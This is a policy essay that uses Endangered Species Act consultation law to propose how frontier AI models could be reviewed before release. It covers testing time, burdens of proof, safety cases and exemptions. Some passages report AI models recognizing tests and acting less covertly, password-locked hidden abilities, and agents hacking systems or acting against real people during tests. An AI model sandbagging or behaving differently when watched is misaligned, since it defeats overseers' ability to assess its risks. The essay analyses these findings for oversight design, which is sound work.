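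METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had about three weeks that spring to test OpenAI's o3. It called this a relatively short time and said it had used only simple software to help the model act as an agent. It expected o3 to score higher if testers put in more effort. The result was therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measurement of what o3 could do, which is a serious limitation in a safety test.

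The complaint persisted in June 2026, when Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, said that limited time had made it hard for outside evaluators to reach firm conclusions. Bearman wanted agencies to be able to use the full 30 days, and said longer access could also leave time to fix any problems they found.

A longer review just before release would still miss some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for a living and would benefit from wider access, but the argument is sound, because a review just before release comes too late to prevent damage that a model does during development.

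Problems with the government's own testing can also delay a review. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most work could resume. A pause of that length could use up nearly all of a 30-day window, so the rules for AI review need some way to pause the deadline.

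### Thirty days or 135?

We can roughly estimate the benefit of giving AI testers the 135 days that the Services get by using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete with a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models have reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

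Suppose that a model with a 27-hour horizon enters review today and the trend continues. The horizon of the newest models is multiplied by 2^(t/110) after t days:

- After 30 days, it is 1.21 times as long, or about 33 hours.
- After 135 days, it is 2.34 times as long, or about 63 hours.

With the longer review, the public would receive a model whose horizon was less than half that of the newest ones. This drawback wouldn't grow with each generation if the review didn't slow development itself, because every model would arrive 135 days late and progress from one to the next would be as fast as before.

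One tester working 40 hours a week has about 170 working hours in a 30-day window and 770 in a 135-day window. That is enough for six 27-hour tasks in the shorter window, or 28 in the longer one. But if horizons keep doubling, then in under ten months a single task at the limit of the newest model's ability will take that tester longer than the 30-day window, and in about 17 months it will take longer than the 135-day window. More than quadrupling the review time therefore delays the point at which the window is too short by less than eight months.

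These dates are not hard limits, because testers can divide the work, prepare tasks in advance and use other AI models to check the results. The underlying measurements are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the ten- and 17-month dates by about four months but hardly change the gap between them, which depends on the doubling time.

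### Is the delay worth it?

Developers have a good case against a flat 135-day wait. Hospitals and banks would wait longer for a model that could find flaws in their software, and attackers could meanwhile use models that had escaped review. A long wait before public release might also encourage companies to keep their best models for themselves. Reviews might also run past the deadline, since NMFS missed the same one in 70% of its formal consultations.

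But skipping a review can cause delays too. Officials took the weakness in Fable 5 seriously only after its launch, and customers then lost the model without warning. A few more weeks of testing before launch would have been less disruptive if it had found the problem. Even a wait of several months is easier to defend when the weights will be published, because the developer can't recall them afterward.

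The better answer to the objection about delay is to do more of the work outside the final window. The White House order already lets developers approach the government about models "under development". If they gave notice when they planned a training run, the government could have staff, secure computers and suitable tests ready on the first day.

A stricter proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would require developers to test each new version of a highly capable model for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. The period would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. It would begin when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, so nobody could quietly substitute another version. Training could continue in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version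 early to deal with a specific incident, an exception far narrower than the one for energy projects. The proposal would catch dangers that a review before public release misses, but it would also slow the developer's own research, and companies would surely resist that.

A short first review would be less risky if it could be reopened after release. The four grounds for reopening a consultation translate fairly well to AI. A review could reopen if misuse exceeded what the testers had expected, if someone found a new way around the safeguards, if the developer gave the model new tools, or if the government identified a new kind of danger. Officials did something similar with Fable 5 in June. As with the dam, reopening works only while somebody still controls the model.

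Rolling access, in which testers work inside a company throughout development, could shorten the final review the most. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Companies have started to try this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Such a team could already know a model well when the final review began, and would mainly need to check what had changed.

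So far these arrangements depend on the companies' permission. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Giving assessors access also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

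## Who must prove what, and what happens when the evidence is unclear?

Some reviews will end without a clear answer, no matter how long the testers have. What happens then depends on who has to produce the evidence, who has to persuade the decision-maker, and who loses if the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. People often lump these three burdens together as "the burden of proof".

A law can place these burdens on different parties. With the steelhead dam, the Corps and the water district have to supply the data. That leaves open whether the Corps must then convince NMFS that the dam is safe or NMFS must show that it is dangerous. If nobody has counted the river's young fish for ten years, neither side may be able to prove its case, so the law has to specify whether the district gets its permit.

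### What Congress wrote

The original Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-205* (1973), required agencies to "insure" that their actions "do not jeopardize" a protected species. Read literally, this left no room for risk. An agency that saw a 10% chance of wiping out a species could hardly say it had insured against doing so. This wording led the Supreme Court to stop Tellico Dam.

Congress softened the Endangered Species Act's jeopardy standard in *Public Law 96-159* (1979). Since then, an agency has had to insure that its action "is not likely to jeopardize" a species, using "the best scientific and commercial data available". The data standard concerns the burden of producing evidence. Agencies must use the data that exist, but they don't have to wait for perfect studies. Under the consultation rules, they must also supply data they can obtain during consultation.

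The new sentence combined a strong word, "insure", with a mild one, "likely". Suppose a biologist thinks the dam has between a 5% and a 70% chance of jeopardizing the steelhead and can't narrow the range. The Corps hasn't made certain that jeopardy is unlikely, but nobody has shown that it is likely, and the statute is unclear about who wins in that case.

The House and Senate negotiators who settled the final text did address this in an explanatory report. They wrote that the language "continues to give the benefit of the doubt to the species" and keeps the burden on the action agency to show that it will comply. That would place both of the remaining burdens on the Corps. But Congress votes on statutes, not on the reports that accompany them. The Services still relied on the sentence for decades and put it in their 1998 handbook.

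### Whales, lobster traps and worst cases

The practice ran into trouble over lobster fishing. North Atlantic right whales get caught in fishing gear, including the ropes that connect lobster traps to buoys. Their population fell from almost 500 in 2011 to 368 by a later estimate. After 17 died in 2017 from ship strikes and fishing gear, NMFS reopened its consultation on the federal lobster fishery. NMFS also licenses that fishery, so one of its divisions consulted another.

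The evidence in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* was poor, as Ginsburg (2023) explained for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Gear known to be from the United States caused only two documented whale deaths or serious injuries between 2010 and 2018. The true number was almost certainly higher, because nobody could trace most of the gear to a country and people probably find fewer than half of the dead whales. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) assigned half of the untraced deaths and half of the unseen ones to US fisheries, and concluded that the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade.

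When NMFS had a range of plausible values, it generally chose one that implied more danger. It admitted that its model "very likely" overestimated the chance that the population would decline. It said it had no choice and cited the sentence from the 1979 report.

NMFS still found no jeopardy because it assumed a four-stage plan would cut entanglements in federal fisheries almost to zero by 2030. The lobstermen sued over this favourable opinion because it depended on restrictions that would cost them $50 million to $90 million in the first six years.

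The court ruled for them. It held that "likely" means more likely than not, and that the best available data are not the most pessimistic data. The court reasoned that if NMFS could count missing data against a project, the word "available" would mean very little. When Congress wants caution, it says so in the statute, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires "an adequate margin of safety". Ginsburg added that restricting a project can also lead to a worst case, because closing a fishery destroys jobs and a presumption in favour of one species can endanger another.

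The argument against stacking worst-case assumptions is a good one. Suppose an estimate needs three independent assumptions, and for each the reviewer picks a value bad enough that the true one has a one-in-five chance of being as bad or worse. The chance that all three true values are at least that bad is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. An official who reads only the final number may not realize that it describes a 1-in-125 case. It is better to estimate the danger honestly, give a range, and apply any extra caution openly when making the decision.

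Ginsburg's opinion is harder to defend where NMFS can't attach even rough probabilities to the outcomes. NMFS must then disregard the possible effect altogether. That leaves the species unprotected from the effect and gives an agency that wants to build something less reason to study it. Ginsburg expected such cases to be rare, because scientists can usually make some defensible estimate.

The court threw out the opinion for those two fisheries because it couldn't tell what share of the deaths NMFS would have assigned to US fisheries without the presumption. It did not hold that 46 was wrong, and NMFS might still defend a similar number as its scientists' best estimate. *Turning Tides*, an article in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, reads the ruling as barring predictive models from jeopardy assessments. That reading seems too broad, since the court promised to defer to predictions that NMFS could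 defend scientifically.

The ruling changed little for the whales in the short run because Congress had already declared the first stage of restrictions sufficient until the end of 2028.

### Which effects count?

A reviewer also has to decide which consequences to consider, and a strict test here can settle a case before anyone weighs the evidence. Under the Services' 2019 rule, a consequence counted only if it would not happen without the project and was "reasonably certain to occur". The reviewer needed "clear and substantial information" to reach that conclusion. Ginsburg relied on this phrase in requiring NMFS to disregard effects it couldn't predict.

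The Services deleted the phrase the next year but kept the rest of the test. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Regulations for Interagency Cooperation* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service, 2024) gives their reasons. The Services said that a rule that made reviewers ignore ambiguous or sparse data could conflict with the statute, because those may be the best data available. Reviewers could fill the gaps with models and expert judgement. The Services also stressed that the Supreme Court has interpreted "insure" to mean make certain or guarantee. They read the whale ruling narrowly, as an objection to a legal presumption and not to scientific judgement under uncertainty.

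Suppose the dam would supply irrigation water, and biologists expect farms to expand and pollute the river. Under the 2019 rule, NMFS needed clear and substantial information about that expansion before it could count the pollution. Under the 2024 rule, well-founded expert judgement could be enough, but pure speculation was not.

In November 2025 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service proposed restoring the phrase to prevent confusion. The proposal also gives reviewers new reasons to exclude an effect. One is that the effect would occur anyway, which adds little to the existing test. Another is that the agency lacks the legal power to prevent it, which could matter a lot. If only the state can regulate the farms, the Corps might not have to count their pollution, even when it is easy to foresee.

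An older definition of "effects of the action" has applied since the California ruling of March 2026, and the consultation proposal was apparently still pending in September. The Fish and Wildlife Service finalized two related proposals in July, one on threatened species and one on critical habitat, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026).

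The critical habitat rule shows how a procedural change can shift a burden. Someone who wants an area excluded must provide credible information about a meaningful economic or other impact. The Service must then analyze the case for exclusion, giving weight to people with expertise or firsthand knowledge unless other information rebuts what they say. A landowner therefore needs only modest evidence to make the Service respond.

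The separate July rule on "harm" may make some damage harder to regulate. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* (2026) notes that habitat damage alone no longer counts as take. For the dam's incidental take statement, NMFS may therefore have to link warmer water to dead or injured steelhead, which is much harder than measuring the river's temperature.

### Who holds the evidence about an AI model?

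NMFS can send its own biologists to a river, but a government tester can't study an unreleased AI model unless the developer provides access. The developer also has the training records, internal test results and logs of how its staff have used the model. So the developer should have to produce most of the evidence, and the government should produce what only it has, such as intelligence about foreign hackers and results from classified tests.

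The reviewer should also be able to assume the worst about evidence that a developer withholds. This doesn't conflict with the reasoning in the whale case, because NMFS assumed the worst about data that nobody had, not data that one side had and wouldn't share.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't clearly assign any of these burdens. Developers choose whether to participate, and because the order requires no finding on release, nobody has to prove anything. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order also gives no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, so a power company seeking access can't tell what it would have to show. The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria that reflect what each organisation does.

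In June the government in effect placed the last burden on Anthropic, which had to withdraw Fable 5 while the two sides argued about how serious the model's weakness was.

### Why a reassuring test result may be wrong

A model that breaks into a realistic test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may just have needed better instructions, better software or more attempts. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. METR warned about this after its three-week test of o3.

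Training can also hide an ability without removing it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. This is encouraging for testers who can retrain a model, but testers who can only send it prompts can't use this method. The researchers also hid these abilities on purpose, which may make them easier to recover than abilities nobody has thought to look for.

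Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance of ranking a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so newer ones can probably do better.

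A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The experiment didn't measure hacking ability. If a model held back its hacking skills in the same way, testers would get a falsely reassuring result and might have no sign of the problem.

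Tests can exaggerate danger too. A practice network may have no defenders watching it, so a model that takes it over might still fail to break into a bank's network. A reviewer who corrects only for hidden ability would repeat NMFS's mistake of adjusting every uncertain number in the same direction.

### Asking the developer to make the case

A government can place the burden of persuasion on developers by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

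A safety case for an AI model starts with a specific claim, such as that selling access to the model will not greatly increase serious cyberattacks. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, the developer might argue that the model can't break into a well-defended network. If the model can, the developer might argue instead that filters block such requests and that staff would notice and stop anyone who got past them.

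Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that developers could use:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- The model is trustworthy even though it could cause one.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

A developer can't argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm if the model is very good at hacking. Showing that the model is trustworthy doesn't help much either if criminals can retrain it, so a developer that wants to publish the model's weights may struggle to make any convincing case for its safety.

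Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed serious fire hazards. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the plane was safe anyway. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thought they should look for ways it could fail.

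These criticisms apply strongly to an AI company that has already announced a launch date. Its staff want the model approved and may understate its risks, much as some agencies understated the harm from their own projects. A long document could also impress a reviewer who lacks the time to check it. But the usual alternative is a set of test scores with no explanation of why they justify the release, and a reviewer can at least challenge the weakest point of a written argument. The reviewer should have a team write the opposing case and give that team enough access to test the developer's claims.

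A safety case also doesn't determine how safe is safe enough. Somebody still has to choose the standard.

### A hundred models

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags four dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about 30% of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous. Of the 86.5 it doesn't flag, one is dangerous, or about 1.2%.

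Suppose the reviewer may hold a model only after showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the reviewer can't hold any flagged models. All five dangerous models are released, as they would have been without testing, even though the test is fairly good.

Now suppose the developer must show that the risk is below 2%. The government then holds every flagged model, which stops four of the five dangerous models but also 9.5 harmless ones. The unflagged models pass because their risk is 1.2%.

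A rule like the 1973 wording, which allowed no risk at all, would hold all 100.

| Rule | Models held | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show no risk | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Developer must show risk below 2% | 13.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Reviewer must show danger is more likely than not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a second test of flagged models | 4.15 | 3.2 | 0.95 |

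The last row assumes that the reviewer gives the flagged models a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. About 77% of the models that fail both tests are dangerous, so the reviewer can now meet the demanding standard. A rule that looks useless with one test can therefore work with more evidence. But the second test adds much less if both tests tend to make the same mistakes.

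The rules also affect whether developers want to test their models. Before any testing, each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer must prove danger, an untested model passes, so a developer gains by avoiding tests. If the developer must show that the risk is below 2%, an untested model's 5% risk is too high, so the developer has a reason to pay for good tests.

Weak elicitation can make this calculation wrong without anyone noticing. If the test actually catches only 40% of the dangerous models, three of them are among the 88.5 that pass. The chance that a passing model is dangerous is then 3.4%, almost three times what the reviewer believes and well above the limit. Before trusting a pass, a reviewer therefore needs evidence that the test catches dangerous models, for instance from trying it on models with deliberately hidden abilities.

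Nobody knows the real share of dangerous models, so a 2% limit would not be as precise as it sounds. It would still force the developer and the reviewer to state their assumptions, which others could then dispute.

### When is each rule defensible?

The choice depends mainly on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from holding a harmless one. Holding the model makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. The threshold should be 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 2% if releasing a dangerous model is 49 times as bad as holding a harmless one. In the example, holding the flagged models is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous one is more than about 2.4 times as bad as holding a harmless one.

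Requiring the reviewer to prove danger is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, adds little to what attackers can already do, and could be withdrawn quickly. The developer can correct some mistakes after release, and delay keeps a useful product from hospitals and banks. The reviewer would still need good access and enough time, because otherwise developers would benefit from withholding information.

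When a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that might enable severe attacks, it should have to prove that the model is safe, because it has most of the evidence and nobody can undo the release. Even then, the developer should have to meet a stated level of risk rather than prove perfect safety, because, as Anthropic rightly said in June, no developer can rule out every jailbreak.

Between these cases, a flag could justify a short hold for more testing, even when it would not justify a refusal. When the hold ended, the reviewer would have to meet the higher standard or allow the release. This would use the 30% result to decide where to look harder, which it is suited for.

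Congress would have to put any of these rules in the statute itself. After the whale case, reviewers can't rely on a committee report or their own handbook to justify giving the public the benefit of the doubt. If Congress wants a model held when the evidence of danger is unclear, it would also have to specify how much risk is too much.

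## Can the reviewer require a different action, and who can override it?

A finding of danger has little effect unless someone has to act on it. Under section 7, a jeopardy finding normally comes with a reasonable and prudent alternative, and a builder that ignores it risks prosecution. But a committee of senior officials can set the finding aside. The committee did so in March 2026 for oil and gas drilling in much of the Gulf of Mexico, after the defense secretary declared that national security required it.

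### Slowing the pumps

Of the four conditions an alternative must meet, only avoiding jeopardy protects the species. The other three (purpose, legal authority and feasibility) protect the builder. For example, if the Corps plans a dam, NMFS can't tell it to open a nature reserve instead, because a reserve wouldn't serve the dam's purpose.

The alternative for the delta smelt was unusually detailed. In December 2008 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that pumping water out of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta would jeopardize the fish. The pumps can pull so hard that two river channels run backwards and carry smelt towards the pumps. The alternative capped this reverse flow during the months when smelt were most at risk. For most of that time the cap could vary between 1,250 and 5,000 cubic feet per second, depending on where surveys found the fish. It also called for more fresh water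 to flow towards the sea in the autumn after a wet year, and for 8,000 acres of restored tidal habitat.

The alternative easily met the first two conditions. The pumps kept supplying farms and cities, and the agencies that ran them had the power to pump less. Feasibility was more disputed, because farmers lost water they depended on. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the opinion in *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Authority v. Jewell* (2014), and ruled that the Service did not have to explain in the opinion why the alternative was feasible. Builders therefore have less protection than the four conditions suggest. The species has no guarantee either, because the Service can only predict that an alternative will avoid jeopardy.

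### Why agencies follow advice they could reject

Formally, a biological opinion is only advice. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon sued over an opinion that called for minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect two endangered species of fish. The government argued that the Fish and Wildlife Service hadn't caused their losses, because the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the reservoirs, was free to reject the opinion. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and Justice Scalia wrote that the Service was well aware of the "virtually determinative effect" of its opinions.

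An agency that rejects an opinion loses the protection of the incidental take statement. Suppose NMFS's statement allows the steelhead dam to kill 200 young fish a year, as long as the water district keeps the fish ladder open and releases cold water in summer. If the district closes the ladder, any steelhead the dam kills could be an illegal take, and people who knowingly break the Act can face fines and prison. The Corps might also have to explain to a judge why it rejected the conclusions of the government's own fish biologists.

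Congress made it dangerous to ignore NMFS's opinion, so NMFS doesn't need a veto. But this works only while accidentally killing protected species is illegal, and the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service put that in doubt in September.

### Minor changes, and making up for dead fish

The Services can require much less when they find no jeopardy. The conditions in an incidental take statement can make only minor changes to the project and can't alter its basic design, location, scope, duration or timing. For a dam that would kill many steelhead without endangering the population, NMFS could require a screen over the water intake or a yearly count of dead fish, but not a lower wall or a different site.

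Because jeopardy findings are so rare, almost all the changes the Services can formally require are minor. They can get larger ones by negotiating, but only if the builder thinks a jeopardy finding is a real possibility.

In November 2025, the Services proposed to forbid offsets, such as restoring a spawning stream elsewhere, which would return them to the position they abandoned in 2024. Opponents of offsets argue that the statute lets the Services "minimize" harm, which ordinarily means reducing it, not compensating for it. They add that a project already complies with section 7 if it doesn't cause jeopardy, so its builder shouldn't have to pay for a bigger fish population.

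Supporters have a good answer to the first point. The statute directs the Services to minimize the *impact* of the take on the species, and a restored stream that produces 200 extra steelhead may do that as well as a screen that saves 200. The stream's benefit is less certain, so the 2024 rule sensibly gave priority to measures that avoid or reduce harm at the site.

### The committee that can permit extinction

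Federal agencies may not jeopardize a protected species unless the Endangered Species Committee grants them an exemption, according to the text in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*. Congress created the committee in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped Tellico Dam. People call the committee the "God Squad" because it can allow a species to die out.

Six members are federal officials: the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The president also appoints someone from each affected state, and the states share one vote. An exemption needs at least five votes, cast in person. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets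 out four tests:

- No reasonable and prudent alternative exists.
- The benefits of the action clearly outweigh those of other courses that would conserve the species, and the action is in the public interest.
- The action is of regional or national significance.
- Nobody has broken the ban on irreversible commitments during consultation.

The action agency, a permit applicant or a state governor can apply for an exemption, but only after consultation has found that the action would violate the Act. The Interior or Commerce secretary has 20 days to check that the applicant consulted in good faith, then 140 days to hold a formal hearing and write a report. The Endangered Species Committee then has 30 days to decide. If it grants the exemption, it must also order measures to limit the damage, at the applicant's expense. The secretary of state can block an exemption that would violate a treaty.

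By 2017, applicants had sought an exemption only six times and received two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*. Kranz's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026) describes the three cases that reached a decision.

The committee's first case was the Tellico Dam. In early 1979, it unanimously refused to exempt the dam because it concluded that the project was not worth even the cost of finishing it. Congress exempted the dam in a spending law later that year.

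The committee was also unanimous in exempting Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened whooping cranes downstream on the Platte River. The builders had already agreed to limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust to protect the birds' habitat.

The third case concerned timber sales in Oregon. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that 52 of them would jeopardize the northern spotted owl, and the Bureau of Land Management sought exemptions for 44. In 1992 the committee exempted 13 by a split vote. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately lobbied committee members. An appeals court ruled that the law forbade such contacts and ordered a hearing into the allegation. The Bureau then dropped the sales, so before 2026 Grayrocks was the only project that went ahead under a committee exemption.

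The ordinary override was therefore hard to obtain. It required a public record and a real comparison of costs, and the committee refused to exempt a dam that was almost finished. Congress could still overrule the committee, but only by passing a law.

### One official's finding

Section 7(j) makes an exemption much easier to get, because the committee must grant one if the defense secretary finds it "necessary for reasons of national security". The Act does not define those reasons or require any particular evidence. Nobody used the provision for more than 40 years.

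In January 2025 President Trump told the committee to meet every quarter, but it did not meet that year. It met on 31 March 2026 to consider oil and gas drilling in the Gulf.

In a May 2025 biological opinion on the drilling, NMFS concluded that ships serving the industry were likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale, a species with about 51 animals left, through collisions. NMFS proposed an alternative centred on developing technology to prevent these collisions. This allowed drilling to continue, and companies followed the required measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

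Defense Secretary Hegseth complained mainly about lawsuits. Environmental groups had sued because they thought the opinion underestimated the danger to wildlife, while Louisiana and the industry had sued because they thought it overestimated it. Hegseth wrote on 13 March that a court might annul the opinion and halt production, which would disrupt military operations and help Iran and Russia. OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reports that he also told the committee about Iran's efforts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

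The members voted unanimously for the exemption, and most said they had no choice. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026), a campaign page for a House bill that would restore the protections. The vote came 18 days after Hegseth's letter, while the Oregon process had taken more than seven months.

The committee's order (*Endangered Species Committee*, Federal Register, 2026) removes the duty to consult and the duty to avoid jeopardy, and lifts the Act's ban on take for the activities it covers. It applies to existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. A lease can last about 40 years, so the exemption could still apply in the late 2060s.

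The order keeps the protective measures that were already part of the drilling programme, but it does not clearly keep the alternative that NMFS added to protect the whale. If that alternative has lapsed, the override removed the main change the review had made.

#### Was the exemption necessary?

Hegseth's fear had some basis, but the risk to oil supplies was speculative. Congress or a court could have dealt with it without exempting the whole programme for decades. A court had annulled the previous opinion in 2024, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could stop or seriously slow all its work in the Gulf. But that court delayed the effect of its ruling until NMFS had finished the new opinion, so there was no gap. Earthjustice, which represents some of the challengers, says Gulf production was at record levels with the protections in place.

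The law may not require a better reason. The committee concluded that section 7(j) overrides "any other provision" of the Act, so the usual application, hearing and tests do not apply. That seems right about the tests, since the committee can't weigh costs and benefits if the statute has already fixed the result. It is less clear that the hearing and report should be dropped too. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service expected the committee to receive the report before voting, even though the vote would be a formality. A hearing would at least have shown the public how the decision could harm the whale, and the report could have suggested ways to protect it.

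The exemption also kept a court from deciding whether the original review was adequate. In June a federal court in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*). WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported another defeat for opponents of Gulf drilling in November.

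Other industries could ask for the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service mentions fishing, as well as water projects if the government treats water supply as a security matter. Those projects could include the pumps that threaten the delta smelt.

### What could an AI reviewer ask a developer to change?

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to require a developer to change how it releases a model, although the Commerce Department set conditions for Anthropic in June. If Congress created that power, a reviewer could choose among at least six measures and test each against the four conditions that a reasonable and prudent alternative must meet in Endangered Species Act consultation.

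The condition about legal authority needs adapting for developers. They usually have the right to change their own products, so the practical limit is what they control.

| Measure | Does it serve the purpose of the release? | Can the developer control it? | Is it feasible? | Does it avoid the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Yes, if wider release follows | Yes, until it publishes the weights | Yes | Only if partners use the time to fix flaws and don't leak the model |
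| Stronger safeguards | Yes, but they block some harmless requests | Yes, on its own servers | Usually | Partly, because someone may find a way around them |
| Withheld functions | For most customers, but not for many security researchers | Yes, on its own servers | Easy for added tools, harder for abilities learned in training | Yes, if attackers need those functions |
| Tighter weight security | Yes, unless the purpose is to publish the weights | Mostly | Expensive against foreign intelligence services | It hinders theft but not misuse by customers |
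| Monitoring | Yes, at some cost to privacy | Only on its own servers | Yes | It can stop repeated attacks but may miss the first |
| Delay | Yes, unless the model becomes outdated | Yes | Yes, if short | Only if someone uses the time |

None of these measures is enough on its own for a very dangerous model, so the reviewer would usually have to combine them. Suppose testers find that a model can take over a well-defended hospital network. The developer could first give the model to hospital software companies and wait 60 days while they fix the flaws it finds. It could then release the model to everyone, but let only verified security firms use it to run programs against outside computers. Monitoring would help catch a firm that abused this access. The testers would still have to try the restricted version, because sensible precautions don't prove that the danger is gone.

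The alternatives a reviewer can propose depend on how the developer describes its purpose. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. If its stated purpose is to earn money or help scientists, selling access through its own servers might serve just as well. If its stated purpose is to let anyone modify the model without permission, selling access would not achieve that, and the reviewer might be able to propose only a delay or more training to remove the dangerous ability. Developers will learn to define their purposes narrowly, as builders do. The reviewer should therefore ask for the purpose in the first release plan, before anyone knows the test results, and be able to refuse the release if no alternative works.

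Conditions are also easier to meet if developers know them in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control based on them. A developer could then build the safeguards during training instead of adding them in the last week before release.

For models that fall short of serious danger, the reviewer should have a smaller power, similar to the Services' power to require minor changes. It could require a developer to keep records of suspicious use or report successful attacks, but not to redesign the product. Offsets are more tempting for AI than for fish, because a developer could give hospitals free help with their security. That help would be worth having, but it wouldn't protect a small business from someone using the same model to rob it. The reviewer should ask for offsets only after the developer has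 reduced the danger in the model itself.

### Could developers get a take statement?

Congress could offer AI developers something like the incidental take statement by protecting them from liability if they followed the reviewer's conditions.

Killing a protected animal is already illegal, but no general federal law forbids releasing a model that later helps a criminal. A hospital that sued the developer after an attack would have to overcome the argument that the hacker caused the damage. Because the developer's liability is uncertain, protection from it may not be worth much. Congress might first have to create a penalty, such as a fine for releasing a covered frontier model that contributes to a serious attack, and then exempt developers that had complied.

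The SAFETY Act of 2002 is a partial precedent. It lets the Department of Homeland Security review counterterrorism products, and caps their sellers' liability after an attack at an amount of insurance that the department sets. Some sellers also get a stronger legal defence, which they lose if they deceived the department. But the Act covers products meant to stop attacks, and a frontier model can also help people carry them out.

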